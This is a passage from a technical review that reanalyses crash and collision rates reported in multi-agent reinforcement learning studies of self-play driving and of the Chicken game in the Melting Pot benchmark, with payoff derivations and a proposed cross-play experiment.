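The closest match to the matrix game is the experiment in Reddi and Vinnicombe's *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*. Two agents start at the edges of a 64 × 64 grid, and each has to reach the opposite edge. An agent is rewarded for arriving, penalized heavily for colliding or leaving on the wrong side, and penalized slightly for every frame it takes. Each agent has its own deep Q-network, which takes recent images of both agents' positions and of the target edge as input.

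When the agents started face to face, one learned to walk straight across and the other to step out of its way first. When their paths crossed at right angles, one went straight and the other waited for it to pass. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected a symmetrical solution, with both agents giving way a little. They attribute the unequal roles to which agent happens to reach its edge first and so finds the reward.

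Which agent goes straight depends on which is first, and the payoffs explain why this arrangement lasts. In their analysis, an agent that avoids the other gets the same reward whatever the other does, so R equals S. The straight threshold is then the reward lost by avoiding, divided by the difference in reward between a straight run and a collision. They don't give the sizes of the rewards, but if an agent loses 2 points by sidestepping and 1,000 by colliding, the threshold is 0.2%. The agent should then step aside unless it is almost certain that the other will.

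In the face-to-face layout, two agents that both move aside can still collide if they step to the same side. This gives the pair another reason to settle into a pattern where one agent never moves aside.

Reddi and Vinnicombe report no collision rate during or after training. The agents must have collided during training to learn the penalty, but it is unknown whether they did so dozens or many thousands of times. The earlier formulas for exploration can't provide an estimate, because they apply to matrix games, where one random action decides the whole round. Here a random action moves an agent by one square, and the agent can often step back in the next frame.

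### Merging into traffic

Tang (2019), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, trained drivers for a zipper merge, where cars from two streams have to change lanes across each other within a short distance. A driver earned 100 points for completing its merge and lost 500 for a collision or 250 for leaving the road. Training had three stages. The first used only rule-based cars. The second used 30% rule-based cars, 30% stage-1 drivers and 40% copies of the current learner. The third used 10% rule-based cars, 20% stage-1 drivers, 30% fixed copies of the stage-2 driver and 40% copies of the current learner.

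The best-known result is that successful merges rose from 63% to 98%. However, the 63% is for rule-based cars among their own kind, and the 98% is for the stage-3 driver in its own training mix. The collision rates, each from 250 trials, give a less flattering picture:

| Driver | Among rule-based cars | Half rule-based, half stage-1 | Stage-2 mix | Stage-3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.8% | – | – | – |
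| Stage 1 | 4.0% | 12.4% | – | – |
| Stage 2 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 3.2% | – |
| Stage 3 | 6.0% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 1.4% |

The rule-based cars rarely collided and failed mostly by not completing the merge. Learning produced many more merges but also more collisions. Among rule-based cars, the stage-3 driver succeeded in 93% of trials and collided in 6%.

The stage-3 driver failed in 1.8% of trials in its own mix. It collided in 1.4% of trials, and in the other 0.4% it must have left the road or run out of time. The collision rate is based on only three or four collisions, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 4%. Tang found that the most common cause of collisions was a sudden stop by the car in front. In another case, the learner braked in time and the car behind ran into it, so neither type of collision was a contest over who yields.

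The 12.4% collision rate looks more like Chicken. Tang warns that a driver trained only among cars that brake and yield will learn to be very aggressive. The stage-1 driver's collision rate tripled when copies of it replaced half of those cars. M-FOS and SHAPER, trained only against naive learners, showed the same weakness in the matrix game.

### A car among pedestrians

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained one car together with 12 pedestrians on a map with two junctions. The pedestrians share a network that decides whether each one goes or waits. A pedestrian who goes has up to a 25% chance of jaywalking, depending on a trait hidden from the car. Episodes last at most 50 seconds, and a collision occurs when the centres of the car and a pedestrian come within 1.5 m of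 each other.

The car reached its goal in 78% of 500 episodes and collided in 14%. The best rule-based driver reached its goal in 35% and collided in 33%. Adding a rule to brake for pedestrians ahead didn't help, because that driver couldn't steer around them. A car that acted at random collided less often than the best rule-based driver, in 25% of episodes, but it reached its goal in only 11%, so a low collision rate per episode can simply mean that a car makes little progress.

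Aryan and colleagues also tested a car that had trained with scripted pedestrians, who never wait. These are the collision rates for both cars with both kinds of pedestrian:

| Car trained with | Pedestrians who never wait | Pedestrians who learned to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | 20% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | 16% | 14% |

Some of the improvement therefore came from the pedestrians, but they waited partly because the rewards encouraged it. Walking earns a pedestrian 0.2 to 0.4 points per time step, and waiting near a fast car earns a bonus of 0.3. If the bonus applies at every step, the encounter fails the test for Chicken, because a pedestrian loses almost nothing by waiting and can still collect the points for walking afterwards.

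Jaywalking accounted for 13% of crossings and 62% of collisions, so a jaywalker was about 11 times as likely to be hit per crossing as someone on a crosswalk. The car evidently did not anticipate jaywalkers, since it averaged 8.1 m/s within 3 m of them, close to its top speed, compared with 5.4 m/s near people on crosswalks.

Yet when Aryan and colleagues removed jaywalking, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. It rose to 18% when 30% of crossings were jaywalking and to 28% when half were. So the 62% isn't the share of collisions that would disappear if everyone used the crosswalks. Perhaps pedestrians who would have jaywalked met the car at a crosswalk instead.

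*Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier study in which both the car and the pedestrian learn, added noise to the pedestrian's perception. As noise increased, the collision rate rose at first but fell at the highest noise levels.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained simulated drivers over 1.6 billion kilometres in the Gigaflow system. One network controls every road user, up to 150 in each simulated world. This is policy self-play, but the road users differ in position, speed, size and destination, and the network can use these differences to determine who goes first.

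In the long test that followed, a driver covered more than 3 million km on average before a collision or a departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. The test traffic was unusually favourable because the drivers were all copies of one driver, and the researchers reduced the random disturbances and set every driver to put safety first.

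Training took place under harsher conditions. Each driver had its own reward weights, which the others couldn't see. Up to 5% of agents sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard at arbitrary moments. The aim was to produce a driver that stays safe without cooperation from others, unlike an agent that expects its opponent to swerve.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the driver among rule-based cars in Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic. The driver collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, or 0.42%. They examined all 187 and attributed 104 to unavoidable behaviour by the rule-based cars and 78 to scenarios that began with a collision already under way. That left five collisions that the driver could have avoided, or 0.011% of scenarios.

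Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller networks in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their better driver collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios. When the car followed the original human driver's path, the rate was 0.61%, so even a competent driver would have some collisions in this test.

They also staged the closest thing to Chicken in any of these studies. In 63 scenarios, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another on a side road, timed to collide if neither changed speed. The cars never collided. The car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although the side road had a yield line. Hiding that line changed the outcome in only one scenario, so the drivers were deciding who went first based on something else, probably their positions and speeds.

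That convention works when the same network drives both cars. A human on the main road expects cars on the side road to yield. In up to 59% of these scenarios, a learned driver on the side road would expect the human to yield, and they would avoid a collision only if one of them reacted in time. If the human were on the side road instead, both might stop. Sisask and colleagues saw such standoffs in another simulator, CARLA, where their driver and an oncoming car braked for each other and then neither moved.

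Of the driver's 15 collisions with other vehicles in CARLA, only two were clear cases of Chicken, and both came from failing to yield at a four-way stop. The other 13 included five sideswipes, three collisions while overtaking in the oncoming lane, and three in which another car hit the driver's car from behind.

### Unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, changed the surrounding traffic while keeping the tested driver the same. They used 1,000 highly interactive and 1,000 random scenarios, all from recorded traffic. The table gives the share of scenarios in which a driver trained by self-play caused a collision. The rates appear to come from one of three training runs.

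| Surrounding traffic | Interactive scenarios | Random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play drivers of the same type | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Aggressive learned drivers | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Rule-based cars | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| A model trained to imitate humans | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Cautious learned drivers | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 9.5% |

In the interactive scenarios, the driver collided at least seven times as often with any unfamiliar kind of traffic as with its own kind. Cautious traffic was more dangerous than aggressive traffic, so others' refusal to yield isn't the only problem. Over 100 billion steps of training, the collision rate with its own kind stayed near zero, while the rate with rule-based cars remained about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement.

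The 21.2% does not estimate how often the driver would hit cars driven by people. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever happens, whereas a human would often brake. In Chicken terms, the replayed car always goes straight, so a driver used to partners that make room will run into it.

The definition of fault also leaves out some collisions that matter in Chicken. A driver is at fault if it closes in on a vehicle within a narrow cone ahead. In most side-on collisions, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Suppose two cars cross at right angles at the same speed and their front corners touch. Each is about 45 degrees off the other's heading, which is outside the cone, and neither is changing lanes. Neither driver is therefore at fault, even though both went straight.

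In interactive scenarios with replayed humans, a rule-based planner caused collisions in 3.1% of scenarios but reached its goal in only 21%. The self-play driver reached its goal in 64%. A hybrid, which used the learned driver only when the planner found no acceptable move, reached its goal in 70% and caused collisions in 11.5%. The planner caused one collision for every seven completed trips, the hybrid one for every six, and the self-play driver one for every three.

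Self-play can also make drivers yield too much. *CounterPlay* (2026) found that after 100 billion training steps, a self-play driver still hesitated until time ran out in some scenarios. In one, it barely moved before a right turn among rule-based cars. The paper proposes returning to a moment before a failure and searching for a driving style that would have prevented it. The improvement ranged from 5.7 points with cautious traffic to 10.0 with replayed humans.

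Drivers from separate training runs could also crash into each other, as separately trained winners might in the matrix game. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested this by pairing drivers from different random seeds. Its method kept its advantage, possibly because drivers from separate runs can all learn to interpret position and speed in the same way. However, an advantage can persist even if all methods' drivers collide more often with drivers from other runs.

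### Changing the collision penalty

Two of the driving studies come close to varying only the crash payoff. In the Tartu simulator, each driver's penalty for hitting another vehicle is multiplied by a random collision coefficient between 0 and 1. Sisask and colleagues found that pairs with both coefficients below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a coefficient below 0.1.

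If the 49% includes the 8%, pairs with two such drivers collided about 13 times as often as pairs with none, and pairs with exactly one collided about 3.6 times as often. When one driver's coefficient was low, the other's made little difference. A careful driver can't see that the other puts little weight on avoiding collisions, and by the time this becomes obvious, it may be too late to brake.

The least careful drivers are not playing Chicken, because they lose less reward by colliding than by waiting. They earn 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so they lose roughly 0.1 by waiting for two seconds. The penalty for a collision at 5 m/s is 1.5 times the coefficient, which is smaller than the loss from waiting when the coefficient is below about 0.07.

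Distelzweig and colleagues cut the collision penalty coefficient of one learned driver from 3 to 0.3, and its collision rate among rule-based cars rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%. The penalty also includes a term that grows with speed, so the total penalty at the driver's average speed of 9 m/s fell by about two-thirds, from 3.9 to 1.2. At the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, reducing the penalty by that much would multiply a low crash rate by more than ten. The crash rate depends much less on the exact penalty when drivers can watch each other and brake, provided the penalty is large enough to make waiting worthwhile.

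### Episodes, encounters and kilometres

These studies count collisions in different units. The distances in the last column below are derived from the road length or the longest distance a car could cover in an episode.

| Test | Unit counted | Collision rate | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, stage-3 driver in its own mix | Merge on a road of about 340 m | 1.4% | About 24 km |
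| Aryan and colleagues, car with learning pedestrians | Episode of at most 417 m | 14% | At most 3 km |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, Waymax | Scenario of under 100 m | 0.42% | At most 24 km |
| The same, avoidable collisions only | Scenario of under 100 m | 0.011% | At most 880 km |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, self-play | Kilometre | – | Over 3 million km, including departures from the road |
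| Sisask and colleagues, staged conflicts | Encounter | 0 of 63 | – |

The same Gigaflow driver went over 3 million km between incidents in one test and at most 880 km between avoidable collisions in another. Unfamiliar traffic explains some of the difference, but the recorded scenarios in the second test also have more conflicts per kilometre, and some contain faulty data. Human crash statistics are different again, because police reports leave out many minor bumps, while a simulator counts any contact.

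The collision rate per kilometre is the number of contested encounters per kilometre multiplied by the share that end in a collision. A driver that has ten such encounters per kilometre and collides in one out of 10,000 will travel 1,000 km between collisions on average. On a quieter road with one encounter per kilometre, the same driver would travel 10,000 km, although it is no better at settling who goes first.

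The crash rate in Chicken corresponds to the collision rate per encounter, which only Sisask and colleagues measured directly. They found no collisions in 63 encounters, which puts the upper limit at 4.6% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a collision. A simulator could easily run that many, but Sisask and colleagues judged their encounters by hand, so someone would first have to automate the check for who yielded.

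## Populations and unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds for testing how learning agents perform with unfamiliar partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained populations of deep agents, then placed some members of each population among "background" agents trained separately for the test. One world is an eight-player game of Chicken. The published results for this game are scores, and nobody appears to have published a crash rate.

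### Chicken on a map

Players walk around a map and pick up red resources, which stand for hawk (going straight), or green ones, which stand for dove (swerving). When one player hits another with a beam, the two meet and receive payoffs from a Chicken table with R = 3, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 0. The straight threshold is 2/(2 + 2), or one half, so players at the mixed equilibrium would crash in 25% of meetings and average 2.5 points. Since T + S is 7 and 2R is 6, a pair earns the most when exactly one player swerves.

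A meeting can also be a partial crash. The red share of a player's resources acts as its probability of playing hawk, and each player gets its expected payoff. If both carry three red and one green, the meeting counts as 56% of a crash (75% × 75%), and each gets 1.5 points.

The rules add a penalty that the table leaves out. After a meeting, the player with the lower payoff leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the payoffs are equal, the player who was hit leaves. A player who yields to a hawk therefore always sits out, while a player who crashes sits out only if the other fired first. Suppose a player loses c points by sitting out and both players are equally likely to fire first. Yielding to a hawk is then worth 2 − c and crashing −c/2, and the straight threshold rises to 1/2 + c/8. One of the trained populations averaged 15.6 points per episode, or about 3 per 200 steps,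 which would put the threshold near 89%. This figure is rough, because a player loses less by sitting out when most of the others are out too, but the rule makes going straight much more attractive than it would be under the table's payoffs alone.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) kept the payoffs but changed this rule. Both players now leave after every meeting, for 50 steps in the eight-player version and 5 steps in a new two-player version, so sitting out no longer favours either action. Everyone also starts with one resource of each colour, which rules out a complete crash. If two players each add five red resources, they both play hawk with a weight of 6/7, so the crash outcome has a weight of 73% when they meet.

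### Eight policies in one population

Leibo and colleagues trained eight separate policies together for a billion steps, with every policy taking part in every episode. They did this once for each of three algorithms: A3C, an established policy gradient method; V-MPO, a newer one with strong results on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for games with several players. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each, in which the players shared their rewards.

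A fixed pair can settle which player yields, but a population can't do so in the same way. Suppose players meet at random, can't see what others have gathered, and each player sticks to one action. Under the payoff table, the population is stable when four of the eight players choose hawk. Six of the 28 possible pairs then consist of two hawks, so 21% of meetings are crashes. If agents from two such populations met, the rate would be 25%. Unlike a fixed pair, such a population keeps crashing among its own members, but those members meet varied partners during training, so they have a reason to learn to watch what a partner gathers.

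Sharing the reward lowers the threshold. When both players count the pair's total, going straight raises that total from 6 to 7 if the other player swerves, and lowers it from 7 to 0 if the other player also goes straight. Going straight therefore raises the expected total only if the other player's chance of doing so is below 1/8. At the mixed equilibrium of this altered game, 1.6% of meetings would end in a crash.

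The table gives the average return per tested agent over an episode. The "exploiter" is an A3C agent trained directly on the given test, so its score roughly indicates the best possible one.

| Test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial OPRE | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The population that trained together | 15.6 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.8 | 24.7 | 22.3 | – |
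| Eight copies of one policy | 14.8 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 21.5 | – |
| Five agents with three hawks | 11.9 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| One agent with seven doves | 70.2 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 26.4 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 98.9 |
| Four agents with four hawks or doves | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Two agents with six grim reciprocators | 30.1 | 26.2 | 24.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
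| One agent with seven "gullible" agents | 14.1 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

The first two rows correspond to algorithm self-play and policy self-play. If half of a population's policies always played hawk, the average payoff would fall in the test with copies, because eight copies of a hawk earn nothing. By the payoff table, it would fall to 57% of its level in the mixed population, provided the number of meetings stayed the same. For the three ordinary algorithms, the average stayed between 92% and 99% of that level, so their policies had probably not split into fixed hawks and doves.

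Each algorithm's scores come from a single training run, so small differences between algorithms may be due to chance. The results also can't show how often training produces a population that crashes heavily.

### Visits from hawks

Three agents trained to play hawk join five from the tested population. A tested agent avoids a crash by gathering green resources before it meets a hawk, or by keeping away from the hawks and meeting other agents from its own population.

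If players met at random, three-sevenths of a tested agent's meetings would be with hawks. Agents that had played hawk half the time at home would have to play it only one time in eight to reach the new mixed equilibrium. They would then crash in about 6% of their meetings and still average 2.5 points. If they kept playing hawk half the time, they would crash in 36% of their meetings and average 1.86 points, a drop of 26%.

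The scores of ordinary A3C, OPRE and V-MPO fell by 24%, 26% and 33%. That is close to the prediction for agents that did not change their behavior, but the prosocial scores make the match weak evidence. Pure doves would lose only 14% per meeting when hawks arrived, because they would sometimes get 2 points instead of 3, yet the prosocial populations lost 52% to 55%. Most of that loss must come from something other than the payoffs for yielding, probably from having fewer meetings. A dove that yields sits out for 200 steps, while the hawk stays in and looks for its next meeting.

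### A lone agent among doves

In this test, the visitor does best by playing hawk. It can't crash as long as the seven doves stick to green resources. The score therefore measures how well an agent exploits partners who yield.

The ordinary agents averaged 70 to 77 points and the prosocial ones 21 to 34. Since no meeting yields more than 5 points, the exploiter's 98.9 points required about 20 meetings per episode. A player that loses every meeting can have at most five, because it sits out for 200 steps each time.

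### Mixed partners and grim reciprocators

When the background population contains both hawks and doves, a tested agent has to see what a partner is gathering before they meet. It can then play dove against a hawk, avoid the hawk, or look for a dove to exploit. A3C scored 15.6 here, the same as with its training partners and slightly more than the exploiter. The prosocial agents scored about half as much as they did among themselves.

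Grim reciprocators play dove until a partner plays hawk against them, and then play hawk against everyone for the rest of the episode. A single betrayal can spread, because the betrayed agent plays hawk against its next partner, which then turns hawk too, until every meeting among the six may be a crash. Visitors can prevent this by playing dove, and Leibo and colleagues suggest switching to hawk only near the end, when it is too late for others to retaliate.

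The scores suggest that betraying the reciprocators earlier earned more points. If the two visitors were the first to betray all six reciprocators, those meetings alone would bring each visitor 15 points, about what the prosocial agents earned in a whole episode. The ordinary agents earned 25 to 30. Any crashes the visitors set off among the reciprocators did not directly lower the visitors' score, because it leaves out the background agents.

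### Strangers who learned from the ordinary payoffs

The "gullible" agents received no special reward for playing hawk or dove. They trained alongside fixed hawks and doves and learned to look for partners gathering green resources and play hawk against them. They are therefore the agents in the suite most similar to those from a separate training run.

A visitor can avoid a crash by playing dove, but the other agent will then exploit it. Leibo and colleagues recommend pretending to gather green and then playing hawk. According to the payoff table, this leads to a crash and earns the visitor 0, while yielding would earn it 2. The tactic can benefit the visitor only because of the rule about sitting out, under which the other agent leaves and the visitor stays if the visitor fires first.

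The prosocial populations did best when their members played together, but they had their worst results in this test, earning about a third as much as they did among themselves. Ordinary agents scored almost as much as the exploiter. The prosocial agents probably scored low because they yielded too readily, so they could crash less often than the higher-scoring agents.

### When a good score requires a crash

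The two-player version in *Melting Pot 2.0* includes partners that copy the tested agent's last move. The best reply is to alternate between hawk and dove, so that the partner always plays the opposite move, for an average of 3.5 points and no crashes. Some of these partners occasionally play hawk by mistake. If that happens when the agent is due to play hawk, they crash once, and an agent that keeps alternating avoids further crashes from that mistake. But if the agent also copies its partner's last move, both will play hawk in every later meeting.

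Another partner starts by playing hawk and begins copying the agent only after the agent has played hawk against it. Agapiou and colleagues say that a good agent should punish this partner, which means crashing on purpose, and then alternate. In a crash the agent loses the 2 points it would have earned by yielding, but alternating then earns it 1.5 points more per meeting than yielding forever. It therefore makes up the loss from a single crash within two meetings and would go on to outscore an agent that never crashes.

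The same punishment has no effect on a partner that always plays hawk. The agent can't always tell in advance which kind of partner it has, so it sometimes has to crash to find out.

### Equal scores with different crash rates

Even with the payoffs known, these scores don't determine the crash rate, because they are totals over an episode with an unknown number of meetings. The following two populations would have the same score under the 2021 rules:

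| Behaviour | Meetings per player | Average payoff per meeting | Score | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays dove | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0% |
| Everyone plays hawk half the time, at random | 6 | 2.5 | 15 | 25% |

The second population crashes in a quarter of its meetings and makes up for it by meeting more often. Avoiding meetings also lowers a score. In the test with three hawks, an agent earns nothing from them if it hides or if it crashes into them every time. Agents that act at random average only 1.0 point when they play each other, most likely because they rarely gather resources and meet.

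The rules set a loose limit on the crash rate. Each meeting sends one player out for 200 steps, so eight players can have at most 40 meetings in 1,000 steps. A3C's score of 15.6 means the eight players earned about 125 points together, which takes at least 18 crash-free meetings. The crash rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 55%. For prosocial OPRE, the population with the highest score, the same calculation gives 0% to 29%.

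In *Melting Pot 2.0*, episodes also vary in length. After the first 1,000 steps, an episode has a 10% chance of ending every 100 steps, so it lasts about 2,000 steps on average.

Leibo and colleagues also measured how the tested agents affected the background agents. In Chicken, the background agents earned far more with prosocial partners than with ordinary ones, though the gains were spread slightly less equally, probably because not every background agent found a dove to exploit. Fewer crashes could explain part of this gain, but so could more yielding. Neither Melting Pot paper reports how many meetings were between two hawks.

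### Later results

Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times and chart their Chicken results as scores. Across the whole suite, their updated A3C ranked first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agents trained on their own reward generally did better than prosocial ones. The exceptions they name include the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, but not Chicken.

*RPM* (2022) tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by training them with policies saved throughout training and sorted by score. These agents outscored all the alternatives in Chicken. One alternative, a form of self-play that also used saved policies, averaged just over 20 points, while OPRE did little better than random play. The Chicken test placed agents among trained doves, so a higher score reflects better exploitation, not fewer crashes. OPRE had earned 72.4 among doves in the 2021 paper after five times as much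 training, so the ranking may partly reflect how fast each method learns.

The most recent Chicken scores appear to be those of Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*. Their method, MRDG, looks up how other agents behaved in similar situations and uses this to generate part of the agent's own network. They compared it with RPM and with two methods for working with unfamiliar teammates, CSP and ODITS, training each four times:

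| Method | Average reward in Chicken | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MRDG | 34 | 7 |
| RPM | 27 | 5 |
| CSP | 26 | 3 |
| ODITS | 20 | 8 |

Each method had only four runs, and MRDG's lead over RPM is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues say that the other methods scored lower because they generally converged on mutual cooperation. If so, those agents rarely crashed, and MRDG may well have crashed more often than they did.

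*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) trained agents to respond as well as possible to populations with different attitudes to other players' rewards. In Chicken, the agents trained against selfish populations did best with unfamiliar partners. They scored 0.745, compared with 0.668 to 0.723 for the other trained agents, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an exploiter scores 0.958. Selfish partners give an agent practice in yielding to hawks as well as exploiting doves, so the result is consistent with fewer crashes, but it doesn't prove that these agents crashed less often.

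In a contest based on Melting Pot, a high total score did not always mean strong cooperative ability. The contest drew 23 teams, and its final round had 51 tests that the teams had not seen. Tešić and colleagues found that the top entries were more likely to score well on tests that required no cooperative ability, and that some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used hand-written rules for particular worlds. In Chicken, an entry could likewise raise its average by exploiting doves while doing poorly against hawks.

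### The missing cross-play experiment

No published experiment appears to have paired Chicken agents from separate Melting Pot training runs. The background agents are unfamiliar to the agents being tested, but the designers mostly trained them to follow a set strategy. An agent from another run of the same algorithm differs from these because it may have learned the same habits as the agent it plays. The closest evidence is still the crashes between M-FOS and SHAPER in the opponent-shaping tournament.

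The two-player version of *Melting Pot 2.0* would suit such an experiment well. For each algorithm, Agapiou and colleagues trained five agents in each of three runs, which gives 75 possible pairs of agents from different runs. Trained agents usually meet more than 50 times in an episode. An experimenter could multiply the two players' shares of red resources at each meeting and average the products to get a crash rate that includes partial crashes.

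If agents kept to fixed roles, with two or three hawks in every group of five, agents from different runs would both choose hawk in 16% to 36% of meetings. A much lower rate would mean that the agents had learned to notice what a stranger was gathering and to give way in time.
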